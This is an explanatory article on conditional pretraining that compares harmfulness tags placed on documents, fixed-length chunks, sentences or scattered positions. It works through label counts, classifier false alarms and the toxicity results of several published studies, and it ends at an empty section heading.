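# Where to put harmfulness tags in pretraining text: sentence, chunk or document

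## What a harmfulness tag is and what it can be attached to

A harmfulness tag is a special token or short phrase that developers add to a language model's training text to label part of it as harmful or harmless. Tagging is an alternative to the more common practice of deleting harmful text before training. Developers can put a tag at the start of a document, at the start of each fixed-length chunk of a document, before each sentence, or at random points inside a harmful passage. The placement determines which words the model associates with the tag, so it affects what the model can learn from it.

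### How a tag works in training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. It processes a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training pushes up the sum

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

An insult counts the same as a recipe in this sum, and the trained model imitates both roughly in proportion to how often each occurs.

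Conditional training changes the training text but keeps the usual next-token objective. A separate harm classifier first gives each stretch of text a score, for example the probability that readers would find it toxic. The developer picks a threshold, puts a harmful tag before each stretch that scores above it and a harmless tag before the rest, and trains the model on the result. Because the tag comes first, the model learns to predict the text given the tag, p(text | tag). At use, the developer puts the harmless tag at the start of the prompt, and the model continues with the sort of text that followed that tag in training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used two invented tokens, one for good text and one for bad. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) used plain English, such as "This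 is a non-toxic post."

Bayes' rule shows what the harmless tag ought to do:

p(text | harmless) = p(text) × p(harmless | text) / p(harmless).

If every text has a definite label, p(harmless | text) is either 1 or 0. The formula then removes all text labelled harmful and scales up the probability of the rest. A perfectly trained model prompted with the harmless tag would therefore write as if its corpus had never contained the harmful text, even though that text also shaped its parameters. The formula also removes any benign text tagged as harmful, so it matters where each labelled stretch begins and ends.

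Deleting harmful text can backfire, which is one reason to tag it instead. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained a model only on the text their classifiers rated safest, and the share of attacks that succeeded against it after later fine-tuning rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. Another reason comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), where adding toxic data to pretraining made the raw model more toxic but made it less toxic once the researchers steered it away from toxicity.

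The two classifiers used in the early tagging studies come from online comment moderation. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, an open model trained on human-labelled comments. Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective API, a Google service. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, that service stops on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to use it to label new text.

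### Three separate choices

Tagging involves three decisions, though papers often describe it as a single step. The first is the scoring unit, which is the stretch of text the classifier reads when it gives a score. The second is the tagging unit, which is the stretch that one tag describes. The third is where to put the tag token.

The scored text, the tagged text and the tag's position can all follow the same unit. Korbak and colleagues scored and tagged single sentences, putting each tag directly before its sentence. Prabhumoye and colleagues cut documents into samples of 2,000 tokens, then scored and tagged each sample whole. The units can also differ. For a comparison method that deleted text, Korbak and colleagues averaged their sentence scores over each document and used the average to decide whether to delete the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with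 token-level data filtering*, removed medical text and added no tags. Their classifier was given the text on both sides of a token but labelled only that token. Maini and colleagues labelled a segment as unsafe and inserted copies of a warning token at random positions inside it, so the tokens did not mark where the segment began or ended.

A tag's position matters because the model predicts from left to right, and a tag can affect only its predictions of the tokens that come after it. The model also learns to predict the tag from the text before it, so a tag in the middle of a passage trains both p(tag | text so far) and p(text | tag).

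A short thread from an imaginary cycling forum shows the four placements. Five of its sentences are civil and one reply is abusive:

> My rear brake squeals in the rain. I cleaned the rim last week and it came back. Try roughening the pads with sandpaper. You are too stupid to own a bike. Sandpaper worked for me. Thanks, I will try it tonight.

| Placement | The thread with its tags |
|---|---|
| Document prefix | HARMFUL My rear brake squeals in the rain. I cleaned the rim last week and it came back. Try roughening the pads with sandpaper. You are too stupid to own a bike. Sandpaper worked for me. Thanks, I will try it tonight. |
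| Chunk tag (chunks of 21 words) | HARMLESS My rear brake squeals in the rain. I cleaned the rim last week and it came back. Try roughening the pads HARMFUL with sandpaper. You are too stupid to own a bike. Sandpaper worked for me. Thanks, I will try it tonight. |
| Sentence tags | HARMLESS My rear brake squeals in the rain. HARMLESS I cleaned the rim last week and it came back. HARMLESS Try roughening the pads with sandpaper. HARMFUL You are too stupid to own a bike. HARMLESS Sandpaper worked for me. HARMLESS Thanks, I will try it tonight. |
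| Scattered tags | My rear brake squeals in the rain. I cleaned the rim HARMFUL last week and it came back. Try roughening the pads with sandpaper. You are too stupid to own a HARMFUL bike. Sandpaper worked for me. Thanks, I will try it tonight. |

A document prefix is one tag at the start that describes the whole document. A chunk is a stretch of text with a fixed number of tokens, cut without regard to where sentences or topics end, so half of the advice about brake pads got a harmful tag. Scattered tags are copies of one tag at random positions inside text labelled harmful, which here is the whole thread. Maini and colleagues inserted copies equal to 5% of the sequence length, or two copies for these 41 words. They left safe text untagged, so the words before the first copy in the last row look the same as the opening of a harmless thread.

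### What each unit does to the label counts

We can count these differences in an invented corpus of 1,000 documents, each 40 sentences long. Of these documents, 100 contain exactly one toxic sentence each and the other 900 are clean, so 100 of the 40,000 sentences are toxic. Suppose for now that each chunk has ten sentences, and that the classifier recognises every toxic sentence and raises no false alarms.

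Sentence tags can follow the classifier's scores directly. If the tagging unit is larger than the scoring unit, the developer needs an aggregation rule to combine the smaller units' scores into one label. The maximum rule gives the larger unit its highest sentence score, while the mean rule gives it the average of its sentence scores.

| Tagging unit and rule | Units marked harmful | Sentences inside those units | Benign share of those sentences |
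|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 100 of 40,000 | 100 | 0% |
| Ten-sentence chunk, maximum | 100 of 4,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Document, maximum | 100 of 1,000 | 4,000 | 97.5% |
| Document, mean | 0 of 1,000 | 0 | – |

The last row depends on the scores. If the toxic sentence scores 0.95 and every other sentence scores 0.02, the document's mean is (0.95 + 39 × 0.02) / 40, or about 0.04, far below a threshold of 0.5. No document gets a harmful tag, so all 100 toxic sentences are in documents tagged harmless. At these scores, a document would need 21 toxic sentences out of 40 to exceed the threshold.

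A developer can lower the cutoff. Korbak and colleagues set the cutoff for their document filter at a percentile of the averages rather than at a fixed score. This guarantees that the filter catches some documents, but they may not be the right ones. A heated but civil argument whose sentences average 0.05 would rank as worse than a quiet document with one outright slur.

Harm in real text can be much denser than one sentence in forty. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model label the individual sentences of harmful chatbot responses. In the 12,677 harmful responses to harmful prompts, which average about 21 sentences each, 46.0% of the sentences were harmful. In the 160 harmful responses to benign prompts, 40.0% were. A single tag on the average response in the larger group would cover slightly more benign sentences than harmful ones. With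 the scores above, that response's mean would be about 0.45, so the mean rule would miss it too. Most of these responses answer harmful prompts, so ordinary web pages are probably closer to the invented corpus, though it is hard to say how much closer.

A model trained on document labels from the maximum rule sees 40 sentences after a harmful tag, though only one of them is harmful. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which words are the reason for a tag. If the model gets this wrong, it may learn to treat ordinary sentences differently because they shared a document with an insult, which is called leakage. All the harm in the invented corpus is local toxicity, meaning harm in a particular sentence or phrase. Documents also differ in genre, the kind of source they come from, such as a forum thread, a court judgment or an encyclopedia article. A model can respond to genre without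 any label for harm. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), starting the prompt with Wikipedia's web address made the output less toxic, even for a model with standard pretraining.

### How errors grow with the length of the unit

Classifiers raise false alarms, and under the maximum rule these make longer units more likely to be wrongly marked. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign sentences and these errors are independent. It flags none of the sentences in a clean unit of n sentences with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the rule wrongly marks the unit with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% for a ten-sentence chunk and 33% for a 40-sentence document.

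In the invented corpus, about 298 of the 900 clean documents would get a harmful tag, compared with the 100 documents that deserve one. With sentence tags, a 1% false-alarm rate on 39,900 benign sentences gives 399 false alarms, four times the number of toxic sentences, but each mislabels one sentence rather than a whole document of forty. Classifier errors would mislabel about 400 sentences under sentence tagging, 3,700 under chunk tagging and 11,900 under document tagging. To mislabel only 5% of clean documents, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per sentence. The usual way to reach that rate is to raise the classifier's threshold, but it then misses milder abuse.

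The assumption of independence is wrong. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared the labels of large language models with those of crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among the comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a second-person word such as "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10%. Errors like these cluster in conversational text. For the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer than 33% of clean documents get a wrong tag, but forum threads get far more than their share of the wrong tags. The study's error rates are also well above 1%, although they apply to whole comments rather than sentences.

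The maximum rule raises false alarms but misses few toxic documents. If a classifier detects 80% of toxic sentences, a document with three of them goes undetected less than 1% of the time. Maini and colleagues applied the same logic across classifiers. They scored each text with two classifiers and kept the higher score, because they cared more about missing unsafe text than about flagging safe text. The mean rule raises fewer false alarms but misses more toxic documents, because one high-scoring sentence barely changes an average over 40 sentences, whether it is a real insult or a false alarm.

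A classifier can also score the long unit directly, which avoids aggregation and so the 1 − 0.99ⁿ problem. HarmFormer, the classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), sorts the text of a web page into safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. Prabhumoye and colleagues scored their 2,000-token samples directly, after finding that averaging scores over the pieces of a longer document was inaccurate. Rathi and Radford's document classifier did better than their token classifier on held-out text, with an F1 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.941 against 0.894, though the reference labels for the two came from different procedures. Scoring long units is harder for toxicity because the common classifiers were trained on short comments, which is the reason Korbak and colleagues gave for splitting documents into sentences before running Detoxify.

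### Sentences that need their context

Short scoring units have a different weakness because some sentences are harmful, or harmless, only in context. "I am going to destroy you tonight" is banter in a thread about a chess match but a threat almost anywhere else. In a post from the *ModelCitizens* dataset (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), the writer proposes to "keep them from coming here in the first place". Those words alone could be about household pests, but the dataset lists the post under Asian people. A classifier that scores one sentence at a time lacks the context to resolve such cases, yet its output still goes into the training text as a tag.

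Studies differ on how often context changes the label, and in which direction. Yue and Vance report that the original raters of replies to news comments, who saw each reply alone, labelled 7.2% of them toxic, while raters who also saw the comment being answered labelled only 1.2% of the same replies toxic. These were different groups of people, so some of the gap may reflect the raters and not the context. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) summarises two earlier experiments that found effects in opposite directions. In one, showing annotators the preceding messages lowered the share of 8,000 tweets labelled abusive from 18% to 10%. In the other, showing the post title and the previous comment changed 5% of the labels on 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, mostly from non-toxic to toxic.

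Suvarna and colleagues found that adding context can raise or lower toxicity ratings within the same dataset. They had a language model write a preceding and a following comment for each post, then asked annotators to rate the post again. With the added context, ratings changed from benign to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to benign for posts about the other five groups. Synthetic conversations are weaker evidence than real ones, but the result suggests that no single correction, such as a lower threshold for short units, could make up for missing context.

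The obvious remedy is to let the classifier read more text than the tag covers. Rathi and Radford did this for medical content, because only the surrounding text can show whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security. The remedy is less reliable for toxicity, because classifiers do not reliably make good use of the extra text. Existing moderation tools averaged 63.6% accuracy on the *ModelCitizens* posts overall and 59.6% on those with added context. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes an attempt to append all the relevant earlier posts to each tweet before classification, which made the classifier worse. A later design that encodes the conversation separately from the post generally did better than plain appending. When Yue and Vance showed Haiku the comment that a reply was answering, the false increase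 in toxicity that it reported for deeper replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of the thread.

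## One tag at the head of a document

A classifier that scores a whole document has the context that a lone sentence lacks. With a document prefix, the developer turns that score into one tag c, puts it before the document's tokens x₁ to xₙ, and trains the model on

log p(x₁ … xₙ | c) = log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | x₁, c) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, c).

This is the usual pretraining sum with every term also conditioned on the tag c, so the model predicts the first and last sentences with the same tag in context.

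For the invented corpus, document tags need 1,000 classifier calls and 1,000 extra tokens, while sentence tags need 40,000 of each. Document tags also leave the text uninterrupted. When the model is used, a single tag before the prompt is enough.

One score can describe a document reasonably well. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared Perspective API's scores for 100 web documents with their own judgements and found 88% agreement. Length is a firmer limit. Prabhumoye and colleagues noted that Perspective API accepts at most about 4,000 tokens and that some documents in their corpus were longer. Labelling those documents takes more than one call and a rule for combining the scores.

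The tag doesn't show where in the document the harm is, and the harm may be in only a small part of it. Gehman and colleagues cut 100,000 web sentences in half and scored each half for toxicity. The two scores had a slight negative correlation (−0.08), so the toxicity was usually confined to one half of the sentence. The model can learn only by comparison across many documents that insults follow the harmful tag more often than harmless text, such as advice about brake pads, does.

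### How much information one tag carries

Without a tag, a model has to infer from the text what kind of document it is reading. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this inference as a sum over the possible labels:

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, c) × p(c | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

In a corpus that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit, for example, a few Reddit-like sentences raise the probability of the Reddit label, and the model's predictions shift towards Reddit. A tag gives the model the label directly, so it doesn't have to infer it from the text. This matters most near the start of a document, where the text offers few clues, and the tag adds nothing once the text has made the source clear.

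The amount by which the tag can reduce prediction error over a whole document is also limited. If the text fully determines the label, Bayes' rule gives p(x | c) = p(x) / p(c) for a document x with tag c. Knowing the tag therefore reduces the model's total prediction error on the document by log₂(1/p(c)) bits. Under the maximum rule, one document in ten in the invented corpus gets the harmful tag. The reduction is then 3.3 bits on a harmful document and 0.15 bits on a harmless one, or 0.47 bits on average.

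These amounts are tiny compared with a document's total prediction error. Gehman and colleagues measured a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.04 on web text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. That is about 4.2 bits per token, or 4,200 bits for a 1,000-token document. Next-token training therefore gives the model little reward for using a document tag, and least for the harmless tag, which developers want to use in prompts. The same small saving recurs in every document, so a long training run may still teach the tag well, though a short one is less likely to.

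### From source codes to toxicity tokens

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale use of prefixes to label where text came from. It trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, 45 Reddit forums and other sources. Text from each source began with that source's "control code". Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene after the code for horror stories and a satisfied customer's review after the code for reviews. Codes could also be combined. The reviews code followed by a rating of 1.0 produced complaints about faulty products.

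A code that names a document's source is true of every sentence in it, since every sentence of a Wikipedia article comes from Wikipedia. This gives source codes an advantage over harm labels, because a document's toxicity label may be true of only one sentence.

Gehman and colleagues applied this design to toxicity. They took the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on untagged text, and trained it further for three passes over about 150,000 randomly chosen web documents, each starting with a toxic or non-toxic token. To test the model, they put the non-toxic token before each of 100,000 prompts, which were the first halves of real sentences, and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. They then measured how often at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations scored at least 0.5 for toxicity.

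They ran the same test on several other methods. Two trained GPT-2 further, one on only non-toxic documents and the other on only toxic ones. The rest change how the model generates text. Vocabulary shifting raises the probability of words associated with non-toxic text, a word filter blocks a list of profanities and slurs, and PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations during generation.

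| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Document tags | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Training on non-toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Training on toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Word filter | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The numbers are the probability of at least one toxic continuation. Document tags helped only a little, and with prompts they did slightly worse than a list of banned words. The average score of the worst continuation fell by 0.02 in each setting, for example from 0.51 to 0.49 on non-toxic prompts. Tagging also made the model slightly worse at predicting web text, with a perplexity of 18.91 against 18.04 for the original.

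The experiment is still a poor test of document prefixes against filtering, because the two training runs used different data. The non-toxic run used the 2% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, while the tagging run used a random sample. Gehman and colleagues do not state the cutoff for the tags. If it was 0.5, the cutoff they use elsewhere, 2.1% of the corpus would count as toxic, and only about 3,200 of the 150,000 documents would have had the toxic token. The other 98% would have had the non-toxic token, which would have carried only about 0.03 bits of information per document. Even a perfect model prompted with that token would produce text like the original corpus with the most toxic 2% removed. PPLM's figures also need some caution because the researchers sampled only ten continuations per prompt for it, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one.

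Google used toxicity control tokens in PaLM 2, a language model from 2023. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining corpus, reports that Google named Perspective API as its classifier but did not disclose the unit of text or the threshold, and gave too little detail about the control tokens for anyone to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 shows that a large developer tried tagging, but it cannot count as evidence about document prefixes because it is unclear what unit of text the tokens described.

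LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, tried more descriptive labels in the same year. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, proposed starting every training example with a set of tags and a short synopsis, like film ratings or the content tags on fan-fiction sites. A separate language model read about 2,000 words of a document and wrote the labels. LAION then fine-tuned existing models of 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters on 600,000 to 2 million labelled examples. Rallio gave a toy example in which different labels made a model act as a helpful or an unhelpful chatbot, but reported no measurements of harm.

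The 2,000 words in LAION's design come to roughly 2,700 tokens in English, but the training examples held only 2,048. The labels on a long article could therefore describe a passage that was missing from the training example they preceded.

### When the prefix is missing

Models train on windows of a fixed number of tokens, so a long document spans several windows. With a window of 4,096 tokens, a document of 10,000 tokens fills two windows and part of a third. A single tag at the head appears only in the first window. The model trains on the remaining 59% of the text without a tag, even if that text contains the harmful content the tag was meant to mark.

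The developer can repeat the tag at the start of each window. Keskar and colleagues did this with the codes that named a document's source, using windows of 256 or 512 tokens, but they did not repeat their other codes. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) likewise attached a document's label to every piece of it in *Beyond URLs*. Repeating a source code is harmless because it stays true throughout the document, but a harm label can be false for most of the pieces.

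Suppose each document in the invented corpus spans four windows of ten sentences, and the one toxic sentence in a toxic document is equally likely to fall in any window. The table compares putting a harmful tag on the first window only with putting one on each of the four.

| Where the document's harmful tag goes | Windows tagged harmful | Tagged windows with a toxic sentence | Toxic sentences in untagged windows |
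|---|---|---|---|
| First window only | 100 | about 25 | about 75 |
| Every window | 400 | 100 | 0 |

Either way, three in four harmful tags precede text with nothing toxic in it. Repeating the tag ensures that every toxic sentence follows a harmful tag, but it does not make the tag more accurate. For that, the developer also has to score each window separately, which amounts to chunk tagging.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* uses web addresses as prefixes and starts every window with a new document, which discards some text. With harm labels, if the discarded text contained the toxic sentence, the harmful tag would remain in front of a clean opening.

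A model that has always trained with prefixes may also perform badly when somebody prompts it without one. In the same study, training only on documents with addresses lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 42.7% to 28.8% when the prompt had no address. Training on plain text for the last 10% of pretraining solved this. Fan and colleagues instead left the label off at random 10% of the time.

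Experiments on artificial languages suggest why the dependence arises. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with prefixes were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. A model that always receives the label gains less in training from learning to infer it. If this carries over to harm tags, a model given a short, untagged prompt might be slower to detect that a conversation is turning abusive, though these studies didn't test that.

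### A tag after the text

A developer can also put the tag at the end of the document. The two orders break up the probability of the text and its tag in different ways:

- Tag first: log p(c) + log p(x | c)
- Tag last: log p(x) + log p(c | x)

With the tag first, the model learns how text differs between labels. The log p(c) term teaches it only how common each tag is, and developers often leave that term out of training. With the tag last, the model learns the text exactly as it would without tags, and the final term trains it to classify the document.

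In principle, a model trained with the tag first can also classify text, and one trained with the tag last can also be used to generate harmless text, but both uses take extra computation. Keskar and colleagues used their prefix model as a classifier by applying Bayes' rule, p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c). They measured how probable a text was after each code for a source and ranked the codes. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." the top result was a legal advice forum. The method was fragile. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top result from a forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations. With a model trained with the tag last, a tag in front of the prompt would have little effect, so the developer would have to generate several texts and keep those that the model itself tags as harmless.

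Fan and colleagues compared labels placed before each document with labels placed after it, but they measured general ability rather than toxicity. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, using several kinds of label. Training without labels gave an average score of 46.7% on nine benchmarks.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
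| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, finer scale | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

The model matched the baseline's final score after 60 billion tokens with the best prefixes and after 80 billion with the best suffixes. Detailed labels worked best as prefixes. The three-level quality score is the most like a harm tag, since it gives each document one of a few values. It helped only when placed after the text, and the gain averaged 0.4 percentage points over three training runs, so it is a weak reason to prefer suffixes.

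The finer quality score had the opposite pattern. It barely helped as a suffix, even though the model learned to predict it accurately. Fan and colleagues suspected that the model used too much of its capacity to predict the score. In support, they found that its internal activations carried less information about a document's topic than those of the model trained on the three-level score. A harm tag has only two values, so this problem is probably less of a concern.

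In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) improved safety with a richer version of the suffix idea. They scored whole documents for harm, then had a language model write a short first-person moral reflection on each harmful one and on an equal amount of benign text. They inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, based it only on the text before that point, and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to predict it. These models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better than models trained on the same corpus with no reflections or with the harmful documents filtered out. The reflections average 53 tokens and include reasons for the judgement, so the result does not show that a bare tag after the text would have a similar effect.

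### Current practice

Filtering remains the usual way to deal with harmful pretraining text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) says most pretraining relies on simple filters that remove a small amount of material, such as pages from particular addresses or text with explicit profanity. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Beam's developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the corpus and left the rest of their safety work to later training. It mentions no harm tags.

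Most recent experiments with labels have moved them away from the head of the document. Maini and colleagues scattered warning tokens through unsafe text, and Minder and colleagues kept the document-level score but replaced the tag with a written comment. Castillo and colleagues replaced the single document label with a separate set of features for each 128-token segment, so the signal changes within a document during training. They also fed these features to the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. An ordinary prefix lacks this protection because it is in the same sequence as the text, and later text can outweigh it.

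## One tag at the head of a fixed-length chunk

Chunk tags avoid the problems that document prefixes have with long documents, because every training window gets its own score and its own label.

In the main experiment, from 2023, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA trained language models from scratch on chunks of 2,000 tokens, which they call samples. The training window held 2,048 tokens, which left 48 for a tag at the head. The untagged baseline used chunks of the same size and filled the spare space with padding, so the tags did not displace any text. The chunks came from a corpus of 339 billion tokens, most of it web pages.

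### Why they cut before scoring

Prabhumoye and colleagues split documents into chunks before scoring them, so each score covered exactly the text that would follow its tag. They rejected scoring each document first and giving its score to all of its chunks, because a document's score can be wrong for any one chunk. Even a document that fits within Perspective API's length limit may be split into several chunks.

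They also tested the reverse shortcut of scoring pieces of a document and averaging the results. They took ten documents of under 10,000 characters and scored each one whole, in 5,000-character pieces, and in 2,000-character pieces. Five were shorter than 5,000 characters, so only the other five test both piece sizes.

| Length in characters | Scored whole | Average of 5,000-character pieces | Average of 2,000-character pieces |
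|---|---|---|---|
| 6,964 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 7,053 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 9,644 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 9,820 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 9,917 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The averages were higher than the whole-document scores for all five documents, though only slightly for the second, and they changed the documents' order. Using the averages would not move any document across a threshold of 0.5, but it would move the last one across 0.1, the cutoff for a non-toxic tag.

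A test on ten documents is little more than an illustration. At the paper's rough rate of five characters per token, all of them would fit into a single chunk, so the test leaves out the long documents that prompted it. It does suggest that Perspective API tends to give long texts lower scores than their parts. If so, a 2,000-token chunk is less likely than a paragraph to reach the 0.5 threshold, and one insult could flag the paragraph but not the chunk.

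### Which chunks got a tag

Prabhumoye and colleagues treated each chunk as follows:

1. Score the chunk with Perspective API.
2. If the score is 0.5 or more, add the toxic tag with a probability of 90%.
3. If the score is below 0.1, add the non-toxic tag with a probability of 50% or 90%, depending on the form of the tag.
4. Leave all other chunks as they are.

They left some eligible chunks untagged so that the model would train on both kinds of text with and without a tag. They expected this to help it generalise.

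The tag takes one of two forms. MEDA (metadata augmentation) adds a score as raw text. It has only two values, "toxicity: 0.5" and "toxicity: 0.1", so a chunk that scores 0.8 still gets 0.5. INST (instruction augmentation) adds a plain English sentence, picked at random from a short list. One of the non-toxic versions is an instruction to complete the text "in a respectable manner".

| Perspective API score | Share of all chunks | Tagged under MEDA | Tagged under INST |
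|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 4.14% | 3.73% | 3.73% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 61.27% | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.1 | 34.59% | 17.3% | 31.13% |
| Total | 100% | 21% | 35% |

The toxic share varied widely by source. It was 18% in BookCorpus2, a collection of books, and 0.1% in NIH ExPorter, a collection of research grant records.

Most chunks had no tag, and the non-toxic tag marked only text from the cleanest 34.59% of the corpus. This low cutoff makes the tag much more informative than one on all chunks below 0.5. By the calculation used above for document prefixes, knowing that a chunk is in the cleanest 34.59% reduces the prediction error by log₂(1/0.3459), or about 1.5 bits, compared with only 0.06 bits for the broader tag. The low cutoff probably helped the tag work a good deal, and a developer could use the same cutoff with document tags.

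### Toxicity with and without the tag

Prabhumoye and colleagues compared the tagged models to the baseline and to a filter that replaced every chunk scoring above 0.5 with a non-toxic one. They used the same *RealToxicityPrompts* test as Gehman and colleagues, and the table again gives the probability of at least one toxic continuation.

| Parameters, training chunks | Baseline | Filter | INST, no tag in prompt | MEDA, non-toxic tag | INST, non-toxic tag |
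|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million, 96 million | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 357 million, 150 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion, 96 million | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion, 150 million | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion, 150 million | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | – | 0.11 |

Across the four smaller runs, INST with its non-toxic tag reduced this probability by an average of about 61%, MEDA with its tag by 54%, and the filter by 17%. At 8.3 billion parameters, INST reduced it by 69.5% and the filter by 19.6%.

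The filter and the tag had different cutoffs, which accounts for some of this gap. The filter removed the worst 4% of chunks, while the tag let the developers ask for text like the cleanest third. In the smallest run, lowering the filter's threshold to 0.4 raised its reduction from 18.5% to 31%, and a threshold of 0.35 raised it to 37%, compared with 59% for INST. The researchers stopped there because they would have struggled to find enough non-toxic text to replace what they removed. A filter with the tag's cutoff of 0.1 would discard 65% of the corpus. Tagging can select very clean text without that loss, which is an advantage over filtering but isn't evidence for putting the tag on a chunk.

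Without a tag in the prompt, both tagged models did worse than the filter. In the four smaller runs, INST reduced the probability by 5% to 10%, MEDA by 9% to 13% and the filter by 16% to 19%. The make-up of the untagged text may explain this. Under INST, only 0.6% of untagged chunks were toxic, compared with 4.14% of the whole corpus, so the model should produce less toxic text than the baseline when the prompt has no tag. But only 5% of untagged chunks came from the cleanest third, and 94% scored between 0.1 and 0.5. A model that imitates this mixture would avoid the most toxic text, but its output would not be especially clean. The developer has to put the tag in every prompt to get the large reduction.

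INST's lead over MEDA is mostly due to its using more tags. In the main runs, INST tagged 90% of the eligible clean chunks and MEDA tagged 50%. The researchers also varied these shares in the smallest run. The table shows the reduction in toxicity probability with the non-toxic tag in the prompt.

| Share of eligible clean chunks tagged | MEDA | INST |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 43.5% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 54.6% |
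| 90% | 59.9% | 59.3% |

Neither form performs consistently better when the same share of chunks is tagged. The larger model also needed fewer tags. At 1.3 billion parameters and 96 million chunks, INST achieved a 59.6% reduction with 11% of eligible clean chunks tagged and a 62.7% reduction with 90% tagged.

Tagging each chunk with its exact score, such as 0.67, worked much less well than using MEDA's two fixed values. The paper's text reports a reduction of 7% for exact scores and 36% for fixed values, but its table gives 49.8% for fixed values, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The model may have learned less from exact scores because they split the training examples among dozens of tags.

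### What the toxicity test measures

In training, each tag described a 2,000-token chunk, but the test uses short prompts and 20-token continuations, so it covers only the first few dozen tokens after the tag. The tag should have its strongest effect there, as with a document prefix. A chunk may be scored as toxic because of a passage 1,800 tokens in, but the test never generates text that far from the tag. Longer continuations could settle whether the non-toxic tag still helps at the end of a long answer.

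Perspective API also supplied both the training labels and the test scores. A model could score well by avoiding whatever the service flags, including its false alarms, while still producing abuse that the service misses. Prabhumoye and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the service's toxicity scores have a 0.97 correlation with human evaluation. That supports the test in general, but they did not have people rate the output of their own tagged models.

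These results aren't comparable with the much smaller effect of Gehman and colleagues' document tags, because the two studies differ in too many ways. Gehman and colleagues only gave an existing model further training, while Prabhumoye and colleagues trained from scratch on at least 96 million chunks and reserved the non-toxic tag for very clean text.

The classifier may also have changed between the studies. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found that Jigsaw often retrains Perspective API. Rescoring the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, with a recent version changed their ranking. Many studies have this problem. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 61 papers that used the service to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Once Jigsaw closes the service, nobody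 will be able to rescore old outputs with a common version.

### Benchmarks and bias detection

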